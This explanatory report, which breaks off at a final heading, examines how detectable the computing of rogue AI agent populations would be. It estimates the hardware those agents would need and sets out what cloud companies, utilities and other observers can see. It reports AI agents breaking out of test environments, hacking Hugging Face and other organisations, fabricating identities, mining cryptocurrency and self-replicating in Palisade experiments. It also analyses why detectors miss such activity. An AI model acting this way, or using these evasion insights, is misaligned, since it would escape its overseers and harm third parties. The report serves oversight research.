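# How visible is the computing behind a rogue AI? Rented cloud GPUs, dedicated clusters and hijacked consumer devices

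## What is a compute footprint, and who is placed to see it?

An AI model runs on physical machines that belong to somebody. A compute footprint is the set of traces that running the model leaves in accounts, payments, networks, electricity use, heat and hardware records. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Compute footprints matter to people who worry about agents slipping out of human control, because an agent may be able to mislead the people it deals with, but it still needs processors, and using them might reveal it.

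A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents running on computing that nobody responsible for the agents controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes how one might arise: an agent gains the ability to copy itself, obtain computing and evade shutdown, and its copies keep running after the original agent's task has ended. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the agent has to copy its model, its application code and the software environment they need onto another machine, and get them working there without human supervision.

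The terms "rogue deployment" and "loss of control" are related to "rogue population" but mean different things. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems, uses "rogue deployment" for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge, which could be inside an AI company's own data centre. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents in use at those companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. "Loss of control" is a stricter term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A few agents on a rented server that the provider could easily shut down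 would be a rogue population but not a loss of control in that sense.

In this report, "rogue" refers only to who controls the machines. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues, and that criticism is fair when the word implies a motive.

### Four ways to get computing

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers set by a long calculation called training. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and the machine doing it must hold the weights in memory. A rogue population could operate using inference alone, so its footprint would look more like a steady load that grows with the number of agents than a giant one-off project. That load would be harder to spot because so much legitimate computing is also inference. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and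 colleagues, 2026) cites industry projections that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI computing by 2026, up from one-third in 2023.

Large models usually run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation. Most are descended from graphics processors and are still called GPUs. Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, so a thousand draw about a megawatt. Running constantly for a year, one H100 uses somewhat less electricity than an average American home.

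An agent could rent such computing from a cloud company, which hires out machines in its data centres by the hour to customers who may never visit them. It could also run on a dedicated cluster, a group of machines that someone has bought for the purpose and wired together to work as one. Or it could run on other people's laptops, phones and television boxes without the owners' knowledge. Security researchers call a group of hijacked devices under one operator a botnet, and criminals have run botnets for decades.

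An agent can also operate with almost no hardware of its own by calling a commercial AI service through an account, sending text to a company's model and acting on the replies. The heavy calculation happens in the company's data centre, and Bollinger and colleagues point out that the agent's own part can run on a consumer laptop. They estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, costing about $75. That comes to about $27,000 a year, which would not stand out among a software firm's bills.

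Such an agent has no accelerators to find. But it depends on one company that can read what it writes and close its account, so this arrangement is a poor basis for a self-sustaining population. An agent with its own copy of the weights avoids that dependence but needs machines to run them. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers the practical steps involved: obtaining the weights, getting onto new machines, finding the money or computing power to pay for them, and staying there. Each step brings the agent into contact with someone who might notice it.

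### The observers

No single observer covers all four routes, and the ones with the widest view see the least detail.

| Observer | Where it has a view | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Rented accelerators | Account details, machines hired, hours, processor load, traffic volumes | Usually the content of the work; the same customer's machines at other companies |
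| Payment firm | Rentals, AI service accounts, hardware purchases | Payer, payee, amount, date | What the buyer does with the computing |
| Electricity utility | Owned clusters; very faintly, hijacked devices | Total use at each meter and its timing | Which equipment draws the power; individual customers inside a data centre |
| Satellite operator | Large owned clusters | Buildings, construction, cooling equipment, surface heat | What the chips calculate; a server room in an ordinary building |
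| Internet provider | Any route that crosses its network | Addresses contacted, volume and timing of traffic | Encrypted content; calculation inside a machine |
| Security software | Hijacked devices and any other machine that has it installed | Running programs, files, processor load | Devices without it, including most television boxes and home routers |
| Device owner | Hijacked devices | Slowness, heat, fan noise, perhaps a higher bill | The cause; the other devices in the botnet |
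| AI service provider | Accounts that call its models | Account details, volume of use and, where its terms allow, the text going in and out | What the agent does between calls; models running elsewhere |

The cloud company and the payment firm are well placed to learn who is paying for the computing, but would struggle to learn what it is used for. The AI service provider may learn an agent's purpose from the text of its requests without learning who holds the account, because the name on it may be false. A utility or a satellite operator can establish that a building uses a great deal of power, but this doesn't prove that the building is used for computing, since aluminium smelters use a great deal of power too.

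Moving the weights can also expose a rogue AI. The files for a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes, and experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that a transfer of that size would look suspicious on a monitored network. A home connection that streams films every evening doesn't get that scrutiny, and smaller models have smaller files.

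Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, and tried to rank the traces a runaway system might leave. Of the twelve they list, five concern infrastructure and most of the others concern what the system does or writes. They rate the value of spotting unexpected connections or replication across infrastructure as high, but the feasibility as low for outsiders and high only for someone with a regulator's access to company data. They are more hopeful about traffic to AI service providers, the lead their interviewees were most confident in. Only a few companies serve the most capable models, and an agent that uses one must send every reasoning step through the company that serves it.

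That argument holds for agents that need a company's model, but not for agents that run openly published weights on their own machines. The paper describes four configurations, from cloud hosting to fully local operation, and acknowledges that outsiders can see less as agents move towards the local end. The interviewees thought an agent's output was the most reliable behavioural sign, for instance when it did far more than its task required. A rogue population might well be discovered through a break-in or a strange email long before anyone checked its power use. The footprint is still worth studying because an agent can change its behaviour more easily than it can reduce its need for hardware.

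### Noticed, recognised, attributed

"Visible" can mean that someone has noticed the computing, recognised it as unauthorised AI, or attributed it to a particular operation, and these meanings are often confused. Suppose the owner of a small office building gets an electricity bill three times the usual size. The owner notices the increase but puts it down to a cold month and a tenant's new freezer, and pays the bill. If an electrician later traces the load to a cupboard and finds a server running a language model that nobody in the building set up, then someone has recognised unauthorised AI. To attribute it, investigators would also have to link that server to others, perhaps through a shared account or controlling address, and show that they all belong to one operation.

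What people can do depends on how much they work out about the computing they see. An unexplained bill alone gives them nothing to act on. If they recognise what a server is running, they can unplug it. They can go after the other copies only if they trace the activity to a particular AI, and even then, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes, no one party may have the authority to shut down machines that belong to many different owners.

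In the summer of 2026, there was a real example at OpenAI, one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world, which was training and testing models in isolated virtual computers. The agents found that they could use an internal server meant for downloading software to leave notes for one another and to send requests to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the server down. The security team opened an incident the next day, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. The team closed the holes it knew of and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed.

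By 8 July the agents had built another one. Within days they were running code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were behind it until 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual use of credentials. This was about eight weeks after the first observation.

The agents were using computing that OpenAI had assigned to its tests, so their usage may not have looked unusual to anyone. The outage and the alert were unrelated to accelerators.

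### Why traces go unread

Detection is difficult partly because, if rogue accounts are rare, even an accurate detector will flag far more innocent customers than rogue agents. Imagine a cloud company with a million accounts, ten of which belong to rogue agents, and a detector that flags 99% of the rogue accounts and only 1% of the innocent ones. (These numbers are invented and favorable to the detector.) It would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent customers. Roughly one alert in a thousand would be real, and the staff reviewing them could easily lose interest before they reached it. Real conditions look worse, because the specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed found rogue computing hard to tell from ordinary automated traffic.

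The companies that hold these records also have little reason to look for a rogue AI. A utility measures electricity in order to bill for it, and a customer who pays on time gives it no reason to ask questions. A payment firm looks for fraud. The organisations that worry about runaway AI mostly hold none of these records, and privacy law and commercial secrecy rightly make them hard to get. Even within one company, the people who have the information may not be the ones who need it, as happened at OpenAI in July. That was not an isolated lapse. Anthropic announced the same month that its Claude model had left test environments and entered the live systems of three organisations, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) says the hacks might have gone unnoticed.

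Gruetzemacher notes that an out-of-control system would need data centres, networks and power supply, among other things, to operate at global scale, and suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. That seems right, but a growing population of rogue AIs is best caught while it is small, when it is also harder to detect.

### Has it happened?

Nobody has confirmed a self-sustaining rogue AI population. In May 2026, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no case outside the laboratory in which a language model running on local hardware had spread itself from machine to machine. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that their detection methods were untested against real incidents because none had been confirmed. After the summer's events, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) reported that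 AI systems had broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement. It described full escape as still hypothetical, and no public report up to early December has changed that.

The Hugging Face attack came closest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. But the agents existed only as long as OpenAI's test runs did. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The attack dwindled, partly for that reason and partly because it was yielding little of use to the agents.

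The lack of a confirmed case is more reassuring the better observers are at confirming rogue populations. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that such a population exists. If observers would confirm nine in ten, the absence of a confirmed case should lower that estimate to about 1%. If they would confirm only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If so, the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it appears, at least for small populations.

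No rogue AI has been confirmed, so the evidence comes from criminal cryptocurrency mining and from experiments. Criminals who mine on stolen computing power have used many of the machines a rogue AI could use, and the same observers were placed to see them. However, people run these operations, and mining software behaves differently from a language model. Experiments show what is technically possible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Palisade Research had models hack their way across test machines, copying themselves as they went. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman judge from simplified tests at Anthropic that small models may be only months away from doing something similar on household devices.

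The real incidents are useful because nobody staged them. In one, an Alibaba-linked agent called ROME diverted computing to cryptocurrency mining. But in every case the model itself ran on computing that its developer provided and could switch off. The incidents are good evidence of how slowly organisations recognise traces they already have, but much weaker evidence of the footprint of agents that had to find their own machines.

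## How much computing does a group of AI agents need?

A group of rogue agents with its own copy of a model needs memory for the weights, more memory for each agent's work in progress, and enough speed for the agents to get anything done. One agent can run on a single graphics card. Based on published figures for current models and chips, a hundred thousand agents working at once would need roughly 3.5 to 71 megawatts of power, depending mostly on which chips they used.

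### Which models could the agents run?

An agent might steal private weights from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but it could also download good weights that many developers publish for anyone to use. The best of these open-weight models are only months behind the best private ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the day a publicly available private model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at a little over four months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

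The lag is longer for hacking, which matters for agents that have to break into the machines they run on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on a set of cybersecurity tests matched the scores private models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Some capable models are about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a home graphics card. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) that it outscored Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, on some coding and computer-use benchmarks.

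### Fitting the weights into memory

The "27B" in that name means 27 billion parameters, or individual weights. At two bytes (16 bits) each, they take up 54 GB of memory. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts that to 13.5 GB. This rounding, called quantisation, makes the model somewhat less accurate.

In practice, the model needs slightly more memory because the software takes up room too. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running the model at home, lists 56 GB at 16 bits, 31 GB at 8 bits and 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits. All three versions fit on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory, and the 4-bit version fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 GB. vLLM's *Qwen3.6 27B*, a set-up guide for the previous version, which is the same size, also lists a single 24 GB card as enough at 4 bits. At 16 bits it recommends two H100s, which leaves room for long conversations.

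A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. Seven H100s could just hold the 4-bit version. Data-centre servers usually have eight GPUs, and eight H100s have 640 GB in total, about what vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recommends for a model of that size.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the formula gives 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The actual files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a cloud company's guide, and they fit on one server with eight of Nvidia's recent B300 chips. On older H200s, the configuration in vLLM's *Kimi K3* spreads the almost identical K3 over two servers. An agent running the best open-weight model would therefore need 8 to 16 data-centre GPUs before it did anything at all. (Splitting a model across scattered home devices is possible in principle, but they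 have much slower links than the GPUs in a server.)

### Working memory and batching

Each agent needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in its conversation so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the cache's size as 64 KiB per token for the Qwen3.8-27B design and 33 KiB for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Agents tend to have long conversations because everything they read from files and tools is added to the conversation. Artificial Analysis recorded coding agents at work for a hardware benchmark, and the agents' requests averaged about 27,000 tokens of input, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. At that length, one agent's cache takes 1.8 GB with the small Qwen model. In the sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median request was 88,000 tokens, which would take 5.8 GB with the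 same Qwen model, and one request in ten was longer than 272,000 tokens.

An H100 that holds the small model at 8 bits has 49 GB of memory left over, enough for at most 27 agents with conversations of 27,000 tokens each, or 8 agents with conversations of 88,000 tokens each.

One GPU can serve all of those agents at once by batching them. To produce a token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, and for a single agent this takes far longer than the arithmetic. A server that handles many agents together reads the weights once and uses them to calculate the next token for every agent in the batch. An H100 can read its entire memory about 40 times a second, so 27 agents sharing one could each get up to 40 tokens a second. Real software would be slower but still workable.

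Batching does slow each agent down. *Qwen3-VL (235B) Stress Testing*, from Vultr, another cloud company, tested a model with 235 billion parameters on eight AMD GPUs. With 5 requests at a time, the server produced 292 tokens a second, or 58 for each request. With 200 at a time, it produced 3,978 tokens a second, or 20 for each request, about a third of the earlier speed.

### From agents to kilowatts

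The number of GPUs a population of agents needs is the number of agents, divided by the number each server can handle, times the number of GPUs per server. The number of agents each server can handle is the hardest of the three to estimate.

AA-AgentPerf directly measures how many AI agents a server can run at once. Artificial Analysis replays recorded agent sessions on the server, including the pauses, and adds agents until the responses become too slow. The first tests, in June 2026, used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. With most requests running at 30 tokens a second or faster, NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per GPU on its H200 and 57.5 on its newer GB300. That is about 11 agents for every eight H200s and 460 for every eight GB300s.

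Much of the fortyfold range is real, because the GB300s sit in racks of 72 that work as one machine, and they handle 4-bit numbers much better than the H200s. But part of it comes from the testing. NVIDIA tuned the software for the newer chips, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s itself and warns that they may have more room to improve (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). A single server of eight B300s falls between the two. Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) lists it at 21,053 agents per megawatt, or about 20 per GPU and 160 per server if a B300 draws as much power as a GB300.

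Those megawatt figures cover only the GPUs and their memory. The results imply that an H200 draws about 0.54 kilowatts under this load and a GB300 about 0.94. Doubling both to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling gives roughly 1 kilowatt per H200 and 2 per GB300.

The table below applies these figures to populations of three sizes. The small-model column uses the memory limits for Qwen3.8-27B on H100s because AA-AgentPerf has no result for a model that small. The two ends of the range correspond to conversations of 27,000 and 88,000 tokens.

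| Agents working at once | Small model on H100s | Large model on H200 servers | Large model on B300 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–2 GPUs, 1–2 kW | 8 GPUs, 8 kW | 8 GPUs, 16 kW |
| 1,000 | 38–125 GPUs, 38–125 kW | 720 GPUs, 720 kW | 56 GPUs, 112 kW |
| 100,000 | 3,700–12,500 GPUs, 3.7–12.5 MW | 71,000 GPUs, 71 MW | 5,000 GPUs, 10 MW |

On full GB300 racks, 100,000 agents would need only about 1,740 GPUs and 3.5 megawatts.

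The amount of computing ten agents need depends almost entirely on model size, because a large model takes a whole server however few agents use it. For a large population, the choice of chip can matter more. A thousand agents running a trillion-parameter model on B300s would need fewer chips than a thousand agents running the small model on H100s might need. But a rogue population may not be able to choose its chips, because the newest ones are scarce and expensive, and anyone who has them is probably already using them.

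These estimates are for busy agents. An agent that spends nine-tenths of its time waiting for email replies needs about a tenth as much processing, provided the server can move its cache elsewhere while it waits. Agents that can work with slow answers also need less. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, each GPU handled 7,855 tokens a second, including input, when every user got 30 a second, but only 2,027 when every user got 200. But Kimi K3 is considerably larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro and may fit fewer agents. *Kimi K3*, from the developers of the model-serving program SGLang, mentions 48 agent sessions on eight GPUs.

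### The Palisade experiment

These sums assume that the agents already have working machines. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether a model could break into a machine and set it up for use. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes more than 1,000 runs. In the basic version, an agent received a single instruction to break into a target machine and install a working copy of a model there. The target had one planted weakness. Palisade counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests, and no human helped along the way.

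| Model doing the hacking | Where it ran | Runs it did not refuse | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's service | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's service | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 31 | 4 (13%) |

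The Qwen models copied their own weights, but Claude and GPT copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it installs another company's model. The percentages also leave out refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. If refusals count as failures, the success rate drops to 15% for GPT-5.4, 27% for Qwen3.6-27B and 73% for Opus 4.6.

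Models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs. That year the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on RepliBench and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat, though they completed many of the steps.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could spread further. It rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working.

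The security expert quoted by Futurism pointed out that malware has copied itself between machines for decades and that Palisade had planted the weaknesses. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about a rogue AI. Palisade itself notes that its targets had no firewall or intrusion detection and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and that the agent knew the target's address from the start. It thinks the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

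All of this makes the success rates a poor guide to what would happen on the open internet, but it barely changes the estimate of the hardware needed. An agent that can hack a simple target, move its own weights and start a working copy needs no more than one A100, an older data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A 24 GB gaming card might be enough, since the same model fits on one when its weights are rounded to 4 bits, but Palisade did not test that, and the rounding might make the model worse at the task. Either setup would draw at most a little over a kilowatt, comparable to a gaming computer or a space heater.

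The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 GB, roughly one byte per parameter, and would take about 16 minutes to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second. Those of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about three and a half hours. Besides the transfer itself, Palisade lists new model-serving software and odd patterns of GPU use as signs of a copy. But large transfers and model servers are routine at any company that works with AI, and each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make.

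### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade published a simulator that projects how fast such copies might spread. Its most alarming projection was about 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

If each copy takes 45 minutes to make another, there are 16 rounds in 12 hours. If 81% of attempts succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 in each round and grows about 13,300-fold over the 16 rounds. This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy as Palisade's, and that nobody shuts down any copies.

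A more basic problem is that the calculation also uses Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, although the copies Opus 4.6 made were copies of Qwen. They would spread at Qwen's rate unless every copy could call on Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's service, and Anthropic could cut off that access. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, the same calculation gives about 96 copies after 12 hours. When Palisade had copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attack further machines, the success rate fell to 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third. At 9%, one copy would become about four after 12 hours.

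These smaller numbers aren't a forecast either, because growth this fast is very sensitive to the success rate, which has been rising quickly. If an open-weight model were as good at replication as Opus 4.6, the original figure would be valid under its own assumptions. Qwen3.8-27B already beats Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks, though not ones that measure replication.

Hardware would still be an obstacle. At two H100s each, 13,300 copies would occupy about 26,600 GPUs and draw about 27 megawatts. Each copy would need a server with two suitable GPUs, an exploitable weakness and an owner who didn't notice the copy running. Palisade itself says that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. After taking over the easily hijacked servers, a population could still add agents by batching more of them onto each copy, without hijacking more machines.

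### Why training would be different

Everything so far concerns inference. Training a large model takes far more computing, mainly because it involves many more tokens. Each token also takes more computing. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about six arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token in training, compared with about two in inference. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in most large models are only a fraction of the total. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

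Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model that runs on eight GPUs, has 32 billion active parameters, and one stage of its training covered about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that stage required about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would need two million hours, so finishing in a month would take about 2,800 H100s and 2.8 megawatts. This excludes training the base model and the later practice on tasks, which can itself be a huge undertaking. Moonshot used 51 million small virtual machines as practice environments for Kimi K3, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

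Training is also harder to spread out. The GPUs have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one place and join them with very fast links. Servers that only run a finished model don't need to communicate with one another, so the 90 H200 servers that could support a thousand agents might sit in 90 different buildings, each drawing 8 kilowatts. An efficient training run of the same size would show up as one large load. A rogue population trying to build a frontier model from scratch would therefore be much easier to find than one using a published model. Adjusting an existing small model takes far less computing and could fit on a server or two.

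### Better models, longer reasoning

The computing needed for a given level of ability is falling. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, produced one in 4 of 31 runs on the same single A100. Designers have also cut the working memory that models need. Among the 2026 models in Raschka's gallery, this memory, called the cache, ranges from about 3 KiB to 350 KiB per token, so 27,000 tokens can take anywhere from less than 0.1 GB to almost 10 GB. Better serving software also helps. SGLang raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 44 to about 423 tokens a second on the same eight GPUs.

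Longer reasoning increases the computing an agent needs, because a model that writes more before it acts occupies the processor for longer and fills more memory. Small models often make up for their size by reasoning longer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that Qwen3.8-27B wrote 160 million tokens to complete a standard set of tests, against a median of 43 million for models of similar size. It came first among the 135 models in its class, but a group of agents using it would need nearly four times the processing per task that the median model's output would suggest. NVIDIA says that a single request from an agent uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

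For agents doing a fixed job, such as the hacking and copying in Palisade's tests, efficiency gains seem to be outweighing the growth in model size, and the hardware required has fallen to a single GPU. The requirement has fallen less for agents that need to match the best private models, because the leading open-weight models keep growing. Moonshot's grew from one trillion parameters in K2.6 to 2.8 trillion in K3. A group of these agents would still need whole servers, and a cloud company is the most obvious place to get them.

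## What can a cloud company tell about a customer who rents GPUs?

A cloud company can usually see how heavily a customer uses its servers but not what the customer uses them for. A rogue AI population that paid its bills and ran a published model would leave plenty of records, but most would look like those of a small software firm.

### From sign-up to shutdown

| Stage | What the company records | What might look wrong |
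|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Name, billing address, internet address, device identifiers, language | Details that conflict, or that match an account the company has closed |
| Payment | Card or bank details, invoices, disputed charges | A cardholder who reports the card stolen |
| GPU quota | Number and type of GPUs requested, sometimes the purpose | A request far too large for the customer's apparent business |
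| Running | Chip-hours, power draw, processor load, network traffic | A sudden change in the account's usual pattern |
| Abuse reports | Complaints from outsiders about spam or attacks | Harm that leads back to a machine the customer was renting |
| Shutdown | Final invoice, stored logs | An unpaid bill |

Cloud companies know more about a customer than what the customer types into a form. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists internet addresses, access times, device identifiers and language among the identity data they hold. These details help identify who is behind an account, because two accounts in different names may share a device or a payment card.

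An AI agent could probably get through an ordinary sign-up. In 2025 UK AISI's *RepliBench* included a simulated registration with Amazon's cloud, and the models it tested were good at navigating cloud companies' websites and ordering suitable machines. But they all failed a simple identity check. UK AISI expected later models to do much better, because image generators were improving quickly.

According to CybersecAsia's *As more AI agents go rogue* (2026), UK AISI reported in August 2026 that an agent built on the model Mythos 5 had fabricated identities during a security exercise and tried to trick the maintainer of a real software project. Inventing a person to write to a volunteer is much easier than passing a serious identity check, so this doesn't settle whether current agents could pass one. An agent with a willing human helper would not need to pass one itself.

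Paying leaves a larger trail than signing up. If each GPU costs $3 an hour, an eight-GPU server costs $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year. The 90 H200 servers that a thousand agents would need to run a large model would cost about $19 million a year, which somebody would have to earn or steal. But plenty of companies that work with AI spend $210,000 a year on cloud computing, so a cloud company has little reason to question a customer who spends that much and pays on time.

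Large cloud companies commonly give new accounts a quota of few or no GPUs. The customer has to ask for more and may have to explain why, so an employee may look at the account before any expensive machine starts.

Once the server is running, the company collects measurements automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the type and layout of the hardware, chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour), power draw and network use. Companies already gather these to bill customers, run their services efficiently and detect fraud. Some also record how busy each GPU's cores are and how fast data moves through its memory. Companies don't collect the customer's code or data, and Seferis and Fist say that doing so would violate the customer's privacy.

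If the agents used a very large model, network records would show a very large download at the start, but the same would be true for any other customer who set up that model. After that, traffic could be light. If the agents' software runs on the same server as the model, the text that passes between the two never leaves the machine, and the company sees only how much data the agents exchange with the internet.

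Abuse reports may be the most useful records. When someone complains of an attack from one of the company's internet addresses, the company can look up who was renting that address at the time. Staff then have a reason to investigate one customer among thousands. But this only happens if the agents do something that a victim notices and reports.

### Fraud scores and odd behaviour

Fraud software combines the sign-up and payment details into a score that estimates how likely an account is to be fraudulent. A card from one country and a billing address in another might raise the score a little. A device already linked to several unpaid accounts would raise it a lot. If the score is high enough, the company may refuse the account, ask for more proof of identity or leave the GPU quota at zero.

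Companies built these systems mainly to avoid losing money. A rogue agent with a stolen card would be a typical target, but one that paid with money it had earned would not. The paying agent's score would probably improve over time, because a history of paid invoices makes an account look safer and often brings a larger quota.

After a customer signs up, anomaly detection software compares the account's activity with its own past, or with that of similar customers, and alerts staff to large differences. If an online shoe shop that has never rented a GPU starts fifty of them at 3 a.m., someone has probably stolen its password. Anomaly detection is therefore good at finding intruders in other people's accounts. But an account that a rogue AI opened for itself has no legitimate history for comparison, and a server that has run at the same load since its first day will look normal compared with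 its own past. Rapid growth might cause an alert, but successful AI start-ups also grow rapidly.

Heavy use may not stand out either. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, considered whether a cloud company could catch misuse, such as using AI to find vulnerabilities in code, by looking for unusual amounts of inference. They thought this could work in principle, but were unsure whether the misuse would involve enough inference for the company to notice, or would continue to. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns one of the largest clouds.

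They give no measurements to support the doubt, but the hardware estimates for rogue populations do. A thousand busy agents running a large model on B300 servers would need about 56 GPUs, and cloud companies rent thousands at a time to single customers. The agents would be more conspicuous at a small company with a few hundred GPUs, where renting 56 would make them a major client.

### Telling training from inference

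A cloud company can learn more by classifying workloads, which means using measurements like power draw and network traffic to work out what kind of computing a job involves. In a large training run, the GPUs work near full power for weeks and exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. In inference, the load rises and falls with incoming requests, and memory traffic can be high while the GPU's cores are partly idle.

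Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that accuracy, a company classifying 10,000 jobs a day would mislabel about 500 of them. The classifiers' developers used data such as the MIT Supercloud dataset, which comes from a university's computing cluster, and combined cluster-wide measurements with measurements of individual machines. Seferis and Fist warn that the public datasets, including MIT Supercloud, don't represent the training of the most advanced models.

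Nobody has systematically tested workload classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also drops when a customer spreads training across several cloud companies. Ansari therefore considers workload classification ready for use with customers who cooperate, but thinks it needs more engineering before anyone relies on it against customers who don't.

Other measurements have similar limits. Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have suggested measuring what share of a chip's instructions are multiply-and-add operations, which make up most of the work in a neural network. This could help distinguish AI from other computing. The H100 already has counters that could be useful here,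 but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari thinks they would be unreliable against a customer who wanted to defeat them.

A perfect classifier would label a rogue population's servers as inference, like those of many honest customers, so the population wouldn't need to disguise anything. The 95% figure doesn't measure the harder task of telling one customer's inference from another's.

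Load and network traffic might help a cloud company tell a public chatbot from a server full of autonomous agents. A public chatbot receives requests from many outside addresses and is busier when its users are awake. A server full of agents might have a steady load all day and night, few incoming requests and many outgoing connections. But a firm that leaves coding agents running over the weekend would produce the same pattern. A cloud company might use the pattern to shorten a list of accounts it already had another reason to check.

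### Splitting work across accounts

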